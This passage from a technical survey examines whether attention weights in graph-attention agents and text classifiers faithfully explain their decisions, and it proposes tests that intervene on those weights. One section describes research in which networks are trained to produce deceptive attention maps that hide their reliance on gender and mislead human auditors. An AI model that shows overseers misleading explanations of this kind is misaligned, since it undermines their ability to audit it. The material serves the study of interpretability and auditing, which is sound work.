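They also tested the agent on new levels without further training. It had trained on levels that needed up to four boxes, and it solved more than 88% of levels that needed six, eight or ten. The agent without attention solved 5% of the levels that needed six boxes and none of the longer ones. On levels that needed combinations of key and lock that had only appeared on wrong paths during training, the agent with attention solved 97% and the agent without it solved 13%. These results are good evidence that attention helped the network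 learn a general relation between keys and locks. But the tests changed only the levels and not the attention weights, so we can't tell from them whether a particular weight affected a particular move.

The same paper has results for seven small tasks from *StarCraft II*, but without attention maps. Attention's advantage is much smaller in these tasks. In a task about defeating enemy units called roaches, the agent scored 303 with attention and 295 without. In a task about collecting minerals and gas, it scored 4,906 with attention and 5,055 without, although according to the paper's text, results with attention were equal or better in every task.

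A driving agent needs far fewer edges. In *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, Leurent and Mercat (2019) trained one to turn left at a simulated crossing with up to 15 vehicles in view. The agent can slow down, speed up or keep its speed, while a separate controller steers. Each node is a vehicle with a position, velocity and heading. Edges connect only the agent's own car to each vehicle, including itself. Only the agent's car has a query, so each of the two attention heads produces one weight per vehicle.

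The network adds the weighted sum to the representation of the agent's own car and then estimates the total future reward for each of the three actions. There are far fewer steps between the weights and the action than in Box-World, so the weights could plausibly explain a decision. The network can also handle any number of vehicles, and their order in the input doesn't affect its estimates.

Leurent and Mercat compared an attention network with two other networks of about the same size across 120 training runs. The network that received the vehicles as a fixed list drove fast and crashed often. The one that received a grid of the road learned to brake but waited until the crossing was empty. The attention network learned to use gaps in the traffic.

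In the maps, one head puts its weight on vehicles coming from the left, and the other on vehicles in front and on the right. The weight on a vehicle tends to grow as it approaches and falls once it has passed. When no other vehicle is a threat, the weight goes to the agent's own car, which is useful because the weights must add up to one. SHA-KG's sub-graph level has no such neutral option, so one of its four sub-graphs always seems to matter.

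One pair of attention maps comes close to explaining a single action. The agent has stopped at the crossing, and most of its attention is on an approaching car that might go in any direction. When the car begins to turn right, out of the agent's way, the attention weight on it drops and the agent accelerates immediately. The drop may not have caused the acceleration, since both could be results of the car's new heading. The heading affects the weight on the car and also the value that the weight multiplies. The agent might have accelerated even with the old weight, because the value now describes a car that is turning away.

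Leurent and Mercat present their reading of the attention maps as qualitative, and they didn't alter any weights to test it. They did compare agents trained under different road rules. An agent trained on a road without priority yielded to oncoming cars, while one trained on a priority road drove more aggressively from the same starting position. This difference in driving, rather than the attention maps, shows that the agents learned how other drivers behave.

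### Traffic signals and the direction of traffic

*CoLight* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2019) represents a road network as a graph in which each node is an intersection with traffic lights. A node's features are the number of vehicles on each lane and the direction that currently has a green light. Each intersection has edges to itself and the nearest intersections, and five edges in total worked best. An agent at each intersection chooses which direction gets the next green light, and its reward is higher when fewer vehicles are queueing. All the agents share one neural network.

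For intersection i, the score of intersection j is

$$e_{ij} = (h_i W_t) \cdot (h_j W_s)^T$$

where h is the encoded traffic at an intersection, and W with the subscripts t and s are learned matrices for the target and the source of the information. Two different matrices allow the importance of j for i to differ from that of i for j. This matters on a one-way avenue, where a queue at one intersection will soon reach the next one downstream but not the one behind it. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the network uses the weighted sum to estimate the value of each possible green light.

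Wei and colleagues tested CoLight in simulations based on traffic data from three cities. With 196 intersections in Manhattan, the average journey took 1,459 seconds under CoLight and 1,633 under MaxPressure, a leading conventional method. With 16 intersections in Hangzhou, it took 297 seconds under CoLight, 345 under separate agents that ignored their neighbours, and 768 under a graph network that treats all neighbours alike. So information from neighbours seems to help only if the network can learn how much weight to give it, although the three methods also differ in other ways.

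The published weights make sense. At one intersection in New York, most of the weight goes to the intersection itself, and upstream neighbours get more than downstream ones. At one in Hangzhou, neighbours on the busy main road get more than those on the side street. Traffic theory had already predicted that upstream intersections could have more influence, so the New York result could have counted against the model, which makes it better evidence than an explanation someone thinks of after looking at a map.

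Still, agreement with an expert's expectations only tests plausibility. The curves are averages over whole episodes of training, so they describe how the network usually distributes its attention at those two places, but can't explain why a signal turned green at a particular moment. The comparison also doesn't involve changing any weights.

Stacking layers makes the attention weights harder to interpret. In the first layer, each intersection gathers information from its neighbours. In the second, it gathers from them again, after they have gathered from their own neighbours. In the paper's New York example, a second layer extends the range from the adjacent intersections to eight in all. A large second-layer weight on the next intersection up the avenue may therefore be due to a queue several blocks further away.

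Using several attention heads makes CoLight harder to interpret, because each head has its own weights and the model averages their outputs. On a grid of 36 intersections, the average journey took 170.1 seconds with five heads and 176.3 seconds with one. A city might accept the extra six seconds to get a single attention map that is easier to read.

### Attention within groups and then across groups

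The design most similar to SHA-KG's stacked one comes from work on games between teams. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Hierarchical Graph Attention Network* (Ryu, Shin and Park, 2019) introduces HAMA, short for Hierarchical graph Attention-based Multi-Agent actor-critic. In its main test, three predators chase three prey among obstacles. Each predator, prey and obstacle is a node, and each agent has edges to the three nearest nodes in each group. The researchers chose the groups in advance, as Xu and colleagues did with SHA-KG's sub-graphs.

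The lower level works within one group at a time. For each visible member j of group k, agent i computes a list of numbers that describes the pair, and a score:

$$h_{ij}^k = f_M^k(s_i, s_j), \qquad e_{ij}^k = f_\alpha^k(s_i, s_j)$$

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the states of the two agents, and each f is a small neural network with two layers. A softmax over the group turns the scores into weights, and the weighted sum is a summary of the group from agent i's point of view:

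$$\alpha_{ij}^k = \mathrm{softmax}_j(e_{ij}^k), \qquad \bar h_i^k = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^k\, h_{ij}^k$$

Both the softmax and the sum cover only the visible members of group k. The upper level then weighs the K summaries against each other:

$$(\beta_i^1, \ldots, \beta_i^K) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f_\beta(\bar h_i^1, \ldots, \bar h_i^K)\big), \qquad h_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_i^k\, \bar h_i^k$$

The agent uses hᵢ to choose its move. The critic has a separate copy of both levels, which also uses the other agents' actions during training.

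HAMA's weights are much easier to combine than SHA-KG's. Each group has a single weight instead of 50, so there is no need for an aggregation rule. Substituting the lower level into the upper one gives

$$h_i = \sum_k \sum_j \beta_i^k\, \alpha_{ij}^k\, h_{ij}^k$$

so the combined weight of agent j is the product of its group's weight and its own weight within the group. These products add up to 1 over all the agents in view. The following numbers are invented, for a predator that can see two teammates and three prey, with the obstacles left out:

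| Agent in view | Weight of its group (β) | Weight within the group (α) | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Teammate 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Prey 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Prey 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Prey 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

Teammate 1 has by far the largest weight within its group, but prey 1 has the largest combined weight. In the published maps, arrow width shows only α, and separate bars at the top show β, so the widest arrow in this example would point to teammate 1. A reader would have to multiply α by β to see that prey 1 has the larger combined weight.

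A member's weight within its group can also be large just because no other member is in view, since α is then 1 whatever the member is doing. In a simpler game with three predators and one prey, every predator that sees the prey gives it an α of 1, and only β can vary.

Ryu and colleagues interpret attention weight on an agent's own group as cooperation and weight on the other group as competition. In the first of two published episodes, predators 1 and 3 give more and more weight to their own group as they drive a prey into a corner together, while predator 2 concentrates on the prey and tries to catch one alone. In the second, the predators shift their attention to the remaining prey as soon as they catch one.

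The shift towards uncaught prey makes sense, because catching the same prey again earns nothing. It is less certain that the weight predators give to their own group shows cooperation. A predator could use its teammates' positions to help them, to avoid following the same prey, or to leave the chase to them. The weight measures how much information about teammates enters the sum, but not what the rest of the network does with it. The paper's description of the maps also doesn't specify whether the weights come from the actor or the critic, and only the actor's weights are used to choose moves.

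Another game, "The More-The Stronger", would have been a good test of this reading. In it, three prey that huddle together are safe unless at least three predators attack as a group. If weight on an agent's own group reflects cooperation, that weight should rise when the prey huddle. Ryu and colleagues report scores for this game but no attention maps.

They did test whether each level of attention helps the predators play. The table gives the average points per step for five versions of the predators, all chasing the prey that HAMA had trained:

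| Version of the predators | Score |
|---|---|
| Attention over individual agents, without groups | 0.07 |
| Groups, without attention | 0.57 |
| Groups, with attention across groups only | 0.37 |
| Groups, with attention within groups only | 1.03 |
| Groups, with both levels (HAMA) | 1.19 |

Dividing the agents into groups helps even without attention, although the version without groups is essentially an earlier system, MAAC, and may differ in other ways. Most of the further gain comes from attention within groups. Adding the upper level raises the score from 1.03 to 1.19, a modest difference given standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.09 and only three random seeds. The upper level alone does worse than no attention at all, yet the explanation in terms of cooperation and competition is based mainly on that level's weights.

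Like the scores of SHA-KG's reduced versions, these results don't link a given weight to a given move. The paper includes no experiment that changes a trained agent's weights and observes what the agent does.

HAMA's design performs impressively. With three prey, its predators scored 3.36 points per step against MAAC's prey, compared with 0.33 for MAAC's own predators. With a single prey, both scored 0.39, which fits the idea that groups help most when a predator has to decide whom to chase and whom to join.

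The trained policies also transfer to larger teams. In a game where agents have to spread out over landmarks without colliding, a policy trained with three agents was able to control 100, which occupied 96% of the landmarks. Under the policy of a rival system whose agents exchange messages, they occupied 81%. The transfer is easier because each agent still sees only the three nearest agents and landmarks, so the graph it computes over hardly changes.

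### Aircraft, exploring robots and warehouse teams

Newer systems apply graph attention to more demanding physical tasks, but they offer less evidence about what the attention weights mean. *DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for simulated air combat between two pairs of aircraft. Each aircraft has a graph whose nodes are itself, its ally, the enemies and any incoming missiles, with edges between all of them. The attention has the same form as in Box-World.

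In this system, the hierarchy is in the decisions rather than the attention. An upper policy gives each aircraft a role, such as leader or supporter, for a fixed number of steps. A lower policy then picks one of 12 commands, such as climbing, turning or launching a missile. The system won up to 87% of its fights in training and averaged a 69.9% win rate in a tournament against the other trained systems.

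Liu and colleagues claim interpretability as well as performance, and offer flight paths as evidence. In one, the supporter flies straight ahead and draws enemy fire while the leader attacks from the side. The tactic is easy to recognise, but the flight path doesn't show which node's weight led to it, and the paper contains no attention maps. The role names should also be treated with caution, because the upper policy outputs a number and the published training objective doesn't tie any particular number to the word "leader".

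Attention maps for this agent would need careful reading. The lower policy also receives the aircraft's observations by a route that bypasses the graph, so an enemy could affect a command without having a large attention weight. An extra training task teaches the network to predict which enemy ranks first under a hand-written formula based on distance, radar locks and missiles already in flight. If the weights favoured one enemy, this could be partly due to that formula.

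In *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments*, Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues (2025) note that learned policies give little insight into how they select actions. They address this with a safety filter rather than an explanation, and they don't claim interpretability. Their robot maps an unknown area full of obstacles. The graph's nodes are the robot's own cell, the eight cells around it, and the *frontiers*, which are free cells next to unexplored ones. The robot's cell and the eight around it are all connected to each other, and each frontier has a single edge to the nearest of these nine cells.

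The network has two layers of GATv2, the version in which different nodes can rank the same neighbours differently. The scores also account for the distance along each edge, whereas SHA-KG's GATs ignore edge labels. The final scores of the nearby cells become the probabilities of moving there. This would be interesting to explain, because a frontier's weight feeds into the score of the cell that leads towards it. A map could, in principle, show that the robot went left because of one large unexplored area.

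Calzolari and colleagues report coverage and safety instead. In random simulated areas of 50 × 50 cells, the robot typically mapped 95% within about 605 steps. A real four-legged robot covered more than 95% of a small arena in 13 steps. If the network picks an impossible move, the safety filter replaces it with the possible move closest in direction. An explanation based only on the weights would then describe a move the robot didn't make. Explaining the actual move would require including the filter as well, as with the graph mask in SHA-KG.

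*MA-VLCM* (Shaik, Parameshwaran and colleagues, 2026) uses graph attention in a critic, which doesn't choose actions, for teams of robots in warehouses and on rough ground. The nodes are robots, and the edges are the communication links between them. The output of a GAT goes into a model that also receives video and a written description of the task, and which estimates the team's future reward. The aim is to avoid training a new critic from scratch for each task.

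The robots run small separate policies that don't include the critic. The critic's attention can shape those policies during training, but it isn't used when a robot acts. A perfectly faithful attention map would therefore explain why the critic rated the team as it did, not why a robot turned left. Shaik and colleagues also describe the original GAT formula, so Brody and colleagues' limit on rankings applies.

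| System | Entities | Levels of attention | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-World agent | Every location in the picture | One, which can repeat | Maps from keys to locks, repeated with arbitrary pairings; scores on new levels |
| Driving agent | Vehicles | One, with two heads | Maps of selected scenes and one full crossing |
| CoLight | Intersections | One or more layers over neighbours | Average weights, compared with the flow of traffic |
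| HAMA | Predators, prey and obstacles | Two: within groups, then across groups | Maps of two episodes; scores without each level |
| DRG-MAPPO | Aircraft and missiles | One, below a separate choice of roles | Flight paths and win rates; no attention maps |
| Exploration robot | Nearby cells and frontiers | Two GATv2 layers | Coverage and safety only |
| MA-VLCM | Robots | GAT inside the critic | Accuracy of the critic's estimates |

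## Testing whether the attention weights affect the action

The driving agent at the simulated crossing accelerated as soon as its attention weight on a turning car dropped. To test whether the drop caused the acceleration, a researcher could keep the scene the same, restore the earlier weight and recompute the action. If the agent still accelerated, the drop wasn't the cause.

In 2019, researchers began a dispute over experiments of this kind on text classifiers, which assign a passage to a class such as "positive review" or "negative review". In most of the disputed experiments, an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the words in order) produces a vector for each word, and an attention layer takes a weighted sum of these vectors. The results are relevant to SHA-KG because it encodes its text with a similar recurrent network, although a classifier makes only one decision per passage.

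### Changing the weights of a trained network

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested this on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. To measure how much the output changed, they used the total variation distance between the old probabilities p and the new ones p′:

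$$\mathrm{TVD}(p, p') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - p'_i|$$

If the probability of "positive" falls from 80% to 75%, and that of "negative" rises to match, the distance is 0.05.

In their first experiment, they shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times while keeping the word vectors fixed. Shuffling the weights of one negative film review changed the output by a median of only 0.006, even though the review had a large weight on the word "waste", which seems like a good reason to call it negative. Many other texts gave similar results, including some where a single word had most of the weight.

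In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For the same review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed the same. They measured the difference between two sets of weights on a scale from 0, for identical sets, to about 0.69, for sets with no words in common. For many texts, the search found weights whose difference from the originals was close to that maximum.

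The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital records. Changing the weights changed the prediction when the network predicted diabetes, probably because a few words in the record are nearly conclusive, but very different weights gave the same answer when it predicted no diabetes. So even within one trained network, the weights can matter for some inputs and not for others.

Jain and Wallace also compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the output's sensitivity to the word and the change in output when the word is deleted. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the sensitivity measure was 0.37 with an LSTM, but about 0.65 with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. They suspect that the LSTM lowers the correlation because it mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector, so that the weight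 on "waste" partly reflects the rest of the review.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs of the attention layer, regardless of how those inputs relate to the original words. Some of their networks have two levels of attention, first over the words in each sentence and then over the sentences. They set the largest sentence weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen sentence.

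Across four datasets, removing the largest weight changed the class in about 9% to 14% of documents. In 84% to 90%, neither removal changed it, although the attention usually covered ten or fewer sentences. When only one of the two removals changed the class, it was usually the removal of the largest weight. The weights are therefore informative, but the decision seldom depends on the sentence with the most attention.

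Repetition partly explains this. Several sentences of a question may show that it is about sport, and any one of them may be enough. SHA-KG's inputs also repeat information. Its extraction program recorded the lantern in two sub-graphs, and the room description and the game's reply are sometimes identical. If removing one copy changes nothing, the agent may still be using the information from the other.

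To deal with repetition, Serrano and Smith kept removing weights from the top of a ranking until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with one based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. In every network with an encoder that mixes neighbouring words or sentences, the number of documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention ranking did. Without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing.

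### Training networks to use different weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the shuffling and the search. The attention layer is trained together with the rest of the network, so weights inserted afterwards are not weights the network would produce. Choosing new weights separately for each text also leaves a lot of freedom. An average film review in their data has 179 words, and therefore 179 weights, but the output is a single number, so it isn't surprising that many combinations of weights give the same output.

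They preferred to retrain the network. In the simplest test, they fixed the attention weights within each text to be equal and trained the rest of the network as usual. The scores below are F1 scores, which are high when a network finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.775 | 0.706 |
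| Type of anemia in hospital records | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| News articles | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |

In the last two tasks, learned weights make almost no difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and leave these tasks out of their further tests. Results from these tasks can't show whether weights are a good explanation in tasks where they do matter.

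They also trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. For hospital records without diabetes, the weights varied widely between networks, so the differences Jain and Wallace found there are less impressive.

Finally, they trained a network to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. For each text, training minimises

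$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where a is the new network, b is the original, KL measures how far apart their weights are, and λ sets how much that difference counts. This is harder than searching text by text, because a single set of parameters has to work for all of them. It still succeeded to a large extent. On film reviews, the new network scored 0.906, and its outputs differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, while its weights differed by 0.405 on the scale that ends at 0.69. But for a given change in output, the text-by-text search had found much larger differences in the weights, so it exaggerated how easy they are to change.

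To test whether the original weights were arbitrary, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to produce different ones. The original weights therefore contain useful information about which words matter for the task, but this isn't quite evidence of faithfulness. The weights may pick out the right words even if the LSTM's prediction didn't depend on them. Because the LSTM computed them from the whole text, they may also carry some context that the simpler network can't get from individual words.

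Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks whose weights hide what the prediction depends on. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^{T} m)$$

Here m is 1 for a forbidden word and 0 for any other, so αᵀm is the total weight on forbidden words. The penalty is zero when that total is 0 and grows without limit as the total approaches 1.

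One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Most of the surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers strengthened this imbalance so that the networks would rely on gender. An LSTM network classified 96.4% of the biographies correctly when they included words such as "she" and "Mr.", and 93.3% when these words were removed. The penalty reduced the words' share of the network's attention from 50.3% to 0.08%, but accuracy stayed at 96.4%, which would have been very unlikely if the network had stopped using gender.

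The networks got around the penalty in at least two ways. In a similar task that depends entirely on pronouns, Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero after training. The LSTM network still got over 99% of cases right, because it had already copied the information into the vectors of neighbouring words. Accuracy fell to about 50% for a network without a recurrent layer, which had instead made the pronouns' vectors so large that they still had an effect when multiplied by a tiny weight.

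The method doesn't always work. When every word of a film review was forbidden and only an irrelevant sentence remained, the LSTM network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%. The larger language model BERT stayed about 90% accurate with almost no attention on the review.

Three graduate students who looked at the surgeon example thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original weights, and none when they saw the misleading ones. They trusted the misleading weights nearly as much as the original ones (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00). Neither SHA-KG's nor HEX-RL's training rewards misleading weights like these. But if a developer added a training term to make attention maps look more sensible, the agent could learn to produce better-looking maps without changing how it chooses actions.

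### Where the two sides disagree

The papers disagree less about facts than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that very different weights can accompany the same predictions. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights they inserted. The factual dispute is mainly about how easily different weights can replace the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter have the better evidence on this, because a network actually computes their alternative weights.

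These researchers also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace want an explanation to identify what was responsible for the output. If one map highlights "waste", another highlights "was", and both fit the same prediction, then in their view neither explains it. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention offers "an explanation; not *the* explanation", so a second one doesn't make the first false. They add that if an explanation only has to be plausible, it doesn't matter that others exist, but people then have to judge whether it is plausible. Pruthi and colleagues consider an auditor, who needs explanations that stay reliable even when the developer wants to mislead. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) uses another standard, which is whether attention maps help people understand a network. Even if the maps don't help, the weights could still be faithful.

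Jain and Wallace's demand for a single explanation seems too strict for an agent's choice of action, because an agent could have two facts in its graph that were each enough to make it take the egg. But a faithful explanation must at least involve something that affects the action. If no change to the attention weights would have made "take egg" less likely, the weights can't be part of the reason the agent chose it.

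Later work tried to make the weights matter more. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) introduces two modified LSTMs, called Diversity and Orthogonal, which are meant to keep the vectors of different words from becoming alike. Shuffling the weights then changed the outputs significantly. A simple calculation shows why similar vectors are a problem. If every input to the attention layer is the same vector h, the weighted sum is

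$$\sum_i \alpha_i h = h \sum_i \alpha_i = h$$

whatever the weights are. The same would be true of SHA-KG if its four sub-graphs had identical vectors.

*Order in the Court* (2021) lists several other fixes, including one that considers each vector's size as well as its weight. This would help expose the enlarged vectors that Pruthi and colleagues found. The paper also cites a more basic objection by Bastings and Filippova, who question the need for faithful attention weights when other methods already measure importance directly.

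*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the original dispute relied mainly on experiments and cites an argument that the answer depends heavily on the task. For SHA-KG and HEX-RL, part of the answer follows from the formulas.

### A route around the sub-graph weights

Both agents add the weighted sub-graphs to a query that already contains an encoded version of the full graph. In SHA-KG, every fact in a sub-graph is also in the full graph, so it can also affect the action through the query, bypassing the sub-graph weights. For example, "egg, is, interactable" could make the agent take the egg even if the sub-graph containing that fact had a weight of zero.

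The earlier example with two positions and two sub-graphs shows what can happen. The query is (2.0, 1.0), the objects in the room are (1.0, 0.2), and the carried objects are (0.4, 0.6). Suppose that the first number of the state vector is the score for "take egg" and the second is the score for "down". If the room's weights at the two positions are a and b, the carried objects have weights 1 − a and 1 − b, and the scores are

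$$\text{take egg} = 2.0 + 1.0a + 0.4(1-a) = 2.4 + 0.6a$$

$$\text{down} = 1.0 + 0.2b + 0.6(1-b) = 1.6 - 0.4b$$

Since a and b lie between 0 and 1, the first score is between 2.4 and 3.0 and the second is between 1.2 and 1.6, so "take egg" has the higher score whatever the weights are. The table gives the results for five sets of weights, with a softmax turning the two scores into probabilities.

| Weights on the room (a, b) | Sub-graph with the larger average weight | Score for "take egg" | Score for "down" | Probability of "take egg" |
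|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.7, 0.5) | Room | 2.82 | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Equal (0.5, 0.5) | Neither | 2.70 | 1.40 | 0.79 |
| Swapped (0.3, 0.5) | Carried objects | 2.58 | 1.40 | 0.76 |
| All on the room (1, 1) | Room | 3.00 | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| All on carried objects (0, 0) | Carried objects | 2.40 | 1.60 | 0.69 |

An explanation based on the original weights would name the room, and one based on the swapped weights would name the carried objects, but the agent prefers the same command in both cases. The weights can still move the probability of "take egg" anywhere between 0.69 and 0.86, which matters because the agent picks its commands partly by chance. So it would be fair to report that attention to the room made "take egg" somewhat more likely, but not that this attention caused the agent to prefer it.

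The argument also works with more positions and sub-graphs, as long as each action's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state vector. At position p, let qₚ be the query's number, vᵢ,ₚ the number of sub-graph i, and dₚ the difference between the coefficients of actions A and B. At each position, the attention weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the weighted sum of the sub-graphs can't fall outside the range of their numbers. The lead of A over B is therefore at least

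$$\sum_p \Big( d_p\, q_p + \min_i d_p\, v_{i,p} \Big)$$

If this is above zero, no set of weights can put B ahead of A. In the example, d is (1, −1), and the formula gives (2.0 + 0.4) + (−1.0 − 0.6) = 0.8, which is the difference between the two scores in the last row of the table.

This proves that the weights can be irrelevant to the choice, but not that they are irrelevant in a trained agent. With a query of (1.0, 1.0) and the same sub-graphs, "take egg" leads by 1.82 to 1.40 under the original weights, but "down" leads by 1.60 to 1.40 when all the weight is on the carried objects, so here the weights can decide the action. The original weights are the same in both cases, so someone who saw only the attention map couldn't tell whether the weights mattered.

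The paper's abstract describes HEX-RL's attention as pointing to the facts "that most influenced the choice of actions". Peng and colleagues can't establish this from the attention weights alone, because the query includes the full graph, which may have had more influence than all the weighted sub-graphs together.

### The comparison with vision

Xu and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace as well as Wiegreffe and Pinter, and they answer the dispute by comparing texts and sub-graphs with regions of a picture.

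The problem with attention weights in LSTM classifiers seems to come largely from the encoder, which mixes the words before the attention layer weighs them. SHA-KG encodes each piece of text and each sub-graph separately, so information from one can't enter the vector of another at that stage. A weight on the carried objects therefore applies only to information about those objects. HEX-RL loses part of this advantage when its explanations point to single nodes, because a GAT mixes each node with its neighbours.

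But larger units don't guarantee that the weights matter. Serrano and Smith removed whole sentences and seldom changed the prediction, although their encoder mixed neighbouring sentences. The comparison with vision also leaves out the route through the query, which exists however large the units are. Success with pictures would be good evidence only if someone had changed the weights and observed a different action, which the Box-World researchers didn't do. The comparison is a reason to expect SHA-KG's weights to be more faithful than word weights, but SHA-KG itself still has to be tested.

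### A procedure for stacked attention

The reduced versions of SHA-KG can't show whether the weights affected a particular action. For that, researchers would need to change the weights inside a trained agent. The methods from the text classifiers need some adjustment, but they would work on SHA-KG or HEX-RL:

1. **Save a varied set of game positions.** For each one, record the texts, the graph, all the weights, the action probabilities and the critic's value estimate. The set should include movement, picking things up and using them, since the weights may matter for some kinds of action only.
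2. **Replace the sub-graph weights and keep everything else fixed.** Try equal weights first, then shuffled ones. Four sub-graphs have only 24 possible orders, so it is easy to test them all. Then set each sub-graph's weights to zero in turn and rescale the others.
3. **Search for weights that change the explanation but not the action.** The new weights should put a different sub-graph first under the aggregation rule. Otherwise the search may only rearrange the 50 weights within each sub-graph and leave the explanation as it was.
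4. **Repeat these steps for the text weights.** They feed into the query, so they can affect the action even if the sub-graph weights don't.
5. **Retrain the agent with its weights fixed to be equal.** The inputs stay the same, so a lower score would be due to the missing weights.
6. **Train a second agent to imitate the first with different weights,** as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, and let it play whole games.
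7. **Repeat the training with several random seeds,** and compare the resulting agents on the same saved positions.

Shuffling is a weak test when the weights are nearly equal, as those of the four sub-graphs seem to be in the *zork1* log, because rearranging equal weights changes nothing in any network. For such positions, the researchers should also try putting all the weight on one sub-graph. However, this extreme change may produce a state vector unlike any from the network's training. A large effect would show that the weights could matter, but not that the nearly equal weights explain what the agent did.

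The search in step 3 is likely to succeed too easily. The 200 sub-graph weights must add up to 1 at each of 50 positions, which leaves 150 numbers free to vary. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to the same freedom in the film reviews. If the search still fails, that is good evidence that the weights affect the action, but if it succeeds, the result needs support from the trained imitation in step 6.

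The test should compare probabilities rather than sampled commands, because two commands drawn from identical probabilities may differ by chance. *Zork1* has 237 command templates, so the researchers can compare the probabilities of all the templates, and then those of the objects for the template the agent originally chose. They should do this before and after applying the graph mask, because the mask might hide an effect by removing the other objects.

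Small effects can add up over a game. If new weights change the action probabilities by a total variation distance of 0.02 at each step, the original and altered agents will pick different commands about 2% of the time, even if they share their random choices as far as possible. Over 100 steps, the chance that they differ at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The weights could therefore affect the course of a game while explaining very little about any single command.

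The results support different conclusions:

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| The version retrained with equal weights scores as well | The game doesn't require learned weights. The original agent may still use its own, but only the tests on saved positions can show that. |
| Retraining with equal weights lowers the score, but replacing the weights at one position changes nothing | The weights are useful in training or elsewhere in the game, but they don't explain this action. |
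| Removing the first-ranked sub-graph changes the probabilities more than removing any other | The ranking is a fair guide to the weights' influence on this action. |
| The value estimate changes but the action probabilities don't | The weights affect the critic's estimate, which doesn't explain the command. |
| An imitating agent plays equally well with different rankings | The same behaviour is possible with another explanation, so the original isn't the only one. |
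| Agents from different seeds play equally well but rank the sub-graphs differently | The ranking describes one trained network and not what the game requires. |

Pruthi and colleagues saw something similar to the second result in preliminary experiments. A few of their networks did better than networks without attention, even after the researchers switched the attention off. The attention had helped during training, but the finished networks no longer needed it.

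The third result should include the size of the effects as well as their ranking. In the egg example, removing the room lowers the probability of "take egg" from 0.81 to 0.69, while removing the carried objects raises it to 0.86. The weights rank the two correctly, since the room has both the larger weight and the larger effect. But the agent still prefers "take egg" after either removal, and an explanation that named only the room would leave out the query, which put the egg ahead.

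## Removing entities and comparing attention with other explanations

Changing an agent's attention weights tests whether the weights affect its action, but not whether the facts they apply to do. The fact "egg, is, interactable" might affect the action through the full graph, whatever weight its sub-graph has. To test a fact, a researcher can delete it from the graph, or change the game so that it is false, and see how the action probabilities change. Saulières calls an explanation counterfactual if it identifies which part of the input must change for the output to change, and notes that such explanations are under-represented in reinforcement learning research.

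### Computing a deletion curve

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the agent is up the tree, its graph has five triples, and "take egg" has a probability of 0.80. The last column shows how much that probability falls when a program deletes each triple. For simplicity, the size of each fall doesn't depend on which other triples the program has deleted.

| Triple | Attention weight | Fall in the probability of "take egg" |
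|---|---|---|
| tree, in, forest | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| egg, is, interactable | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| you, in, tree | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| egg, in, nest | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| you, have, leaflet | 0.10 | 0.00 |

To get the deletion curve for attention, the program deletes the triple with the largest attention weight, recomputes the probability, and repeats with the next triple until none is left. A ranking is better if the probability falls earlier. Useful comparisons are the best possible curve, which comes from deleting the triples with the largest effects first, and the average curve over all possible orders.

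| Triples deleted | Attention order | Best order | Random order (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The area under a curve sums it up in one number:

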